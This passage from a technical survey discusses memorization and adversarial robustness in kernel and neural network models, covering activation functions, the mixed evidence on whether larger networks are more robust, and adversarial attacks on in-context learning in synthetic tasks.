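That model is stable, with a sensitivity of only about 1.4, and its output at an unrelated input is about 0.04 in size. Suppose we keep half of a training input and replace the rest with fresh random values. The new input's dot product with the original is about 0.5, so the model's output is about 0.5² = 0.25 times the original label. This is about six times the typical output at an unrelated input, so half of a training input is almost always enough to recover the memorized label from the sign of the output.

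Robustness and memorization also depend on different features of the activation. The robustness proof for tangent kernels requires σ′ to average zero, which removes the constant term c₀ from the expansion of σ′, but c₀ does not appear in γ. For the square activation, the expansion has only the linear term c₁, which gives the largest possible γ for a given background. It therefore keeps the model stable at new inputs but does not prevent it from memorizing backgrounds.

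In the interpolating models with sensitivity of order √n, fitting more noisy samples makes the gradient larger, but memorization of backgrounds weakens with more data if the test error falls. This memorization does not require label noise, because the core part of the input can determine the label completely.

### Are larger trained networks more robust?

The evidence on network size is mixed. Madry and colleagues, as cited by Egosi and colleagues, observed that wider networks tended to be more robust, even without adversarial training. The universal law is consistent with this but does not imply it. In experiments on random labels by Vardi and colleagues, extra width barely helped.

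With adversarial training, the arrangement of the parameters can matter more than their number. *GRAPE* (2026) describes a study by Huang and colleagues in which larger adversarially trained networks were not necessarily more robust, and shrinking the last stage sometimes helped. *GRAPE* proposes starting with a small network and adding neurons during adversarial training. In the exact theory of random-features models, extra width can also hurt under adversarial training, but these models have only one hidden layer, so the theory can't explain why shrinking a deep network's last stage would help. The universal law uses the total number of parameters, regardless of stage.

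*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports a more favourable result for in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. The experiments used synthetic tasks, five model capacities from 16 to 256 and eight random seeds. The number of extra examples a model needed to keep its error at a fixed level under attack grew roughly with the square of the attack's size, and larger models needed fewer for the same attack.

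This is evidence that more capacity can help, but not that larger models memorize training labels more smoothly, because the examples are given in the input rather than used for training. The tasks are also synthetic, so it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to large language models trained on ordinary text.
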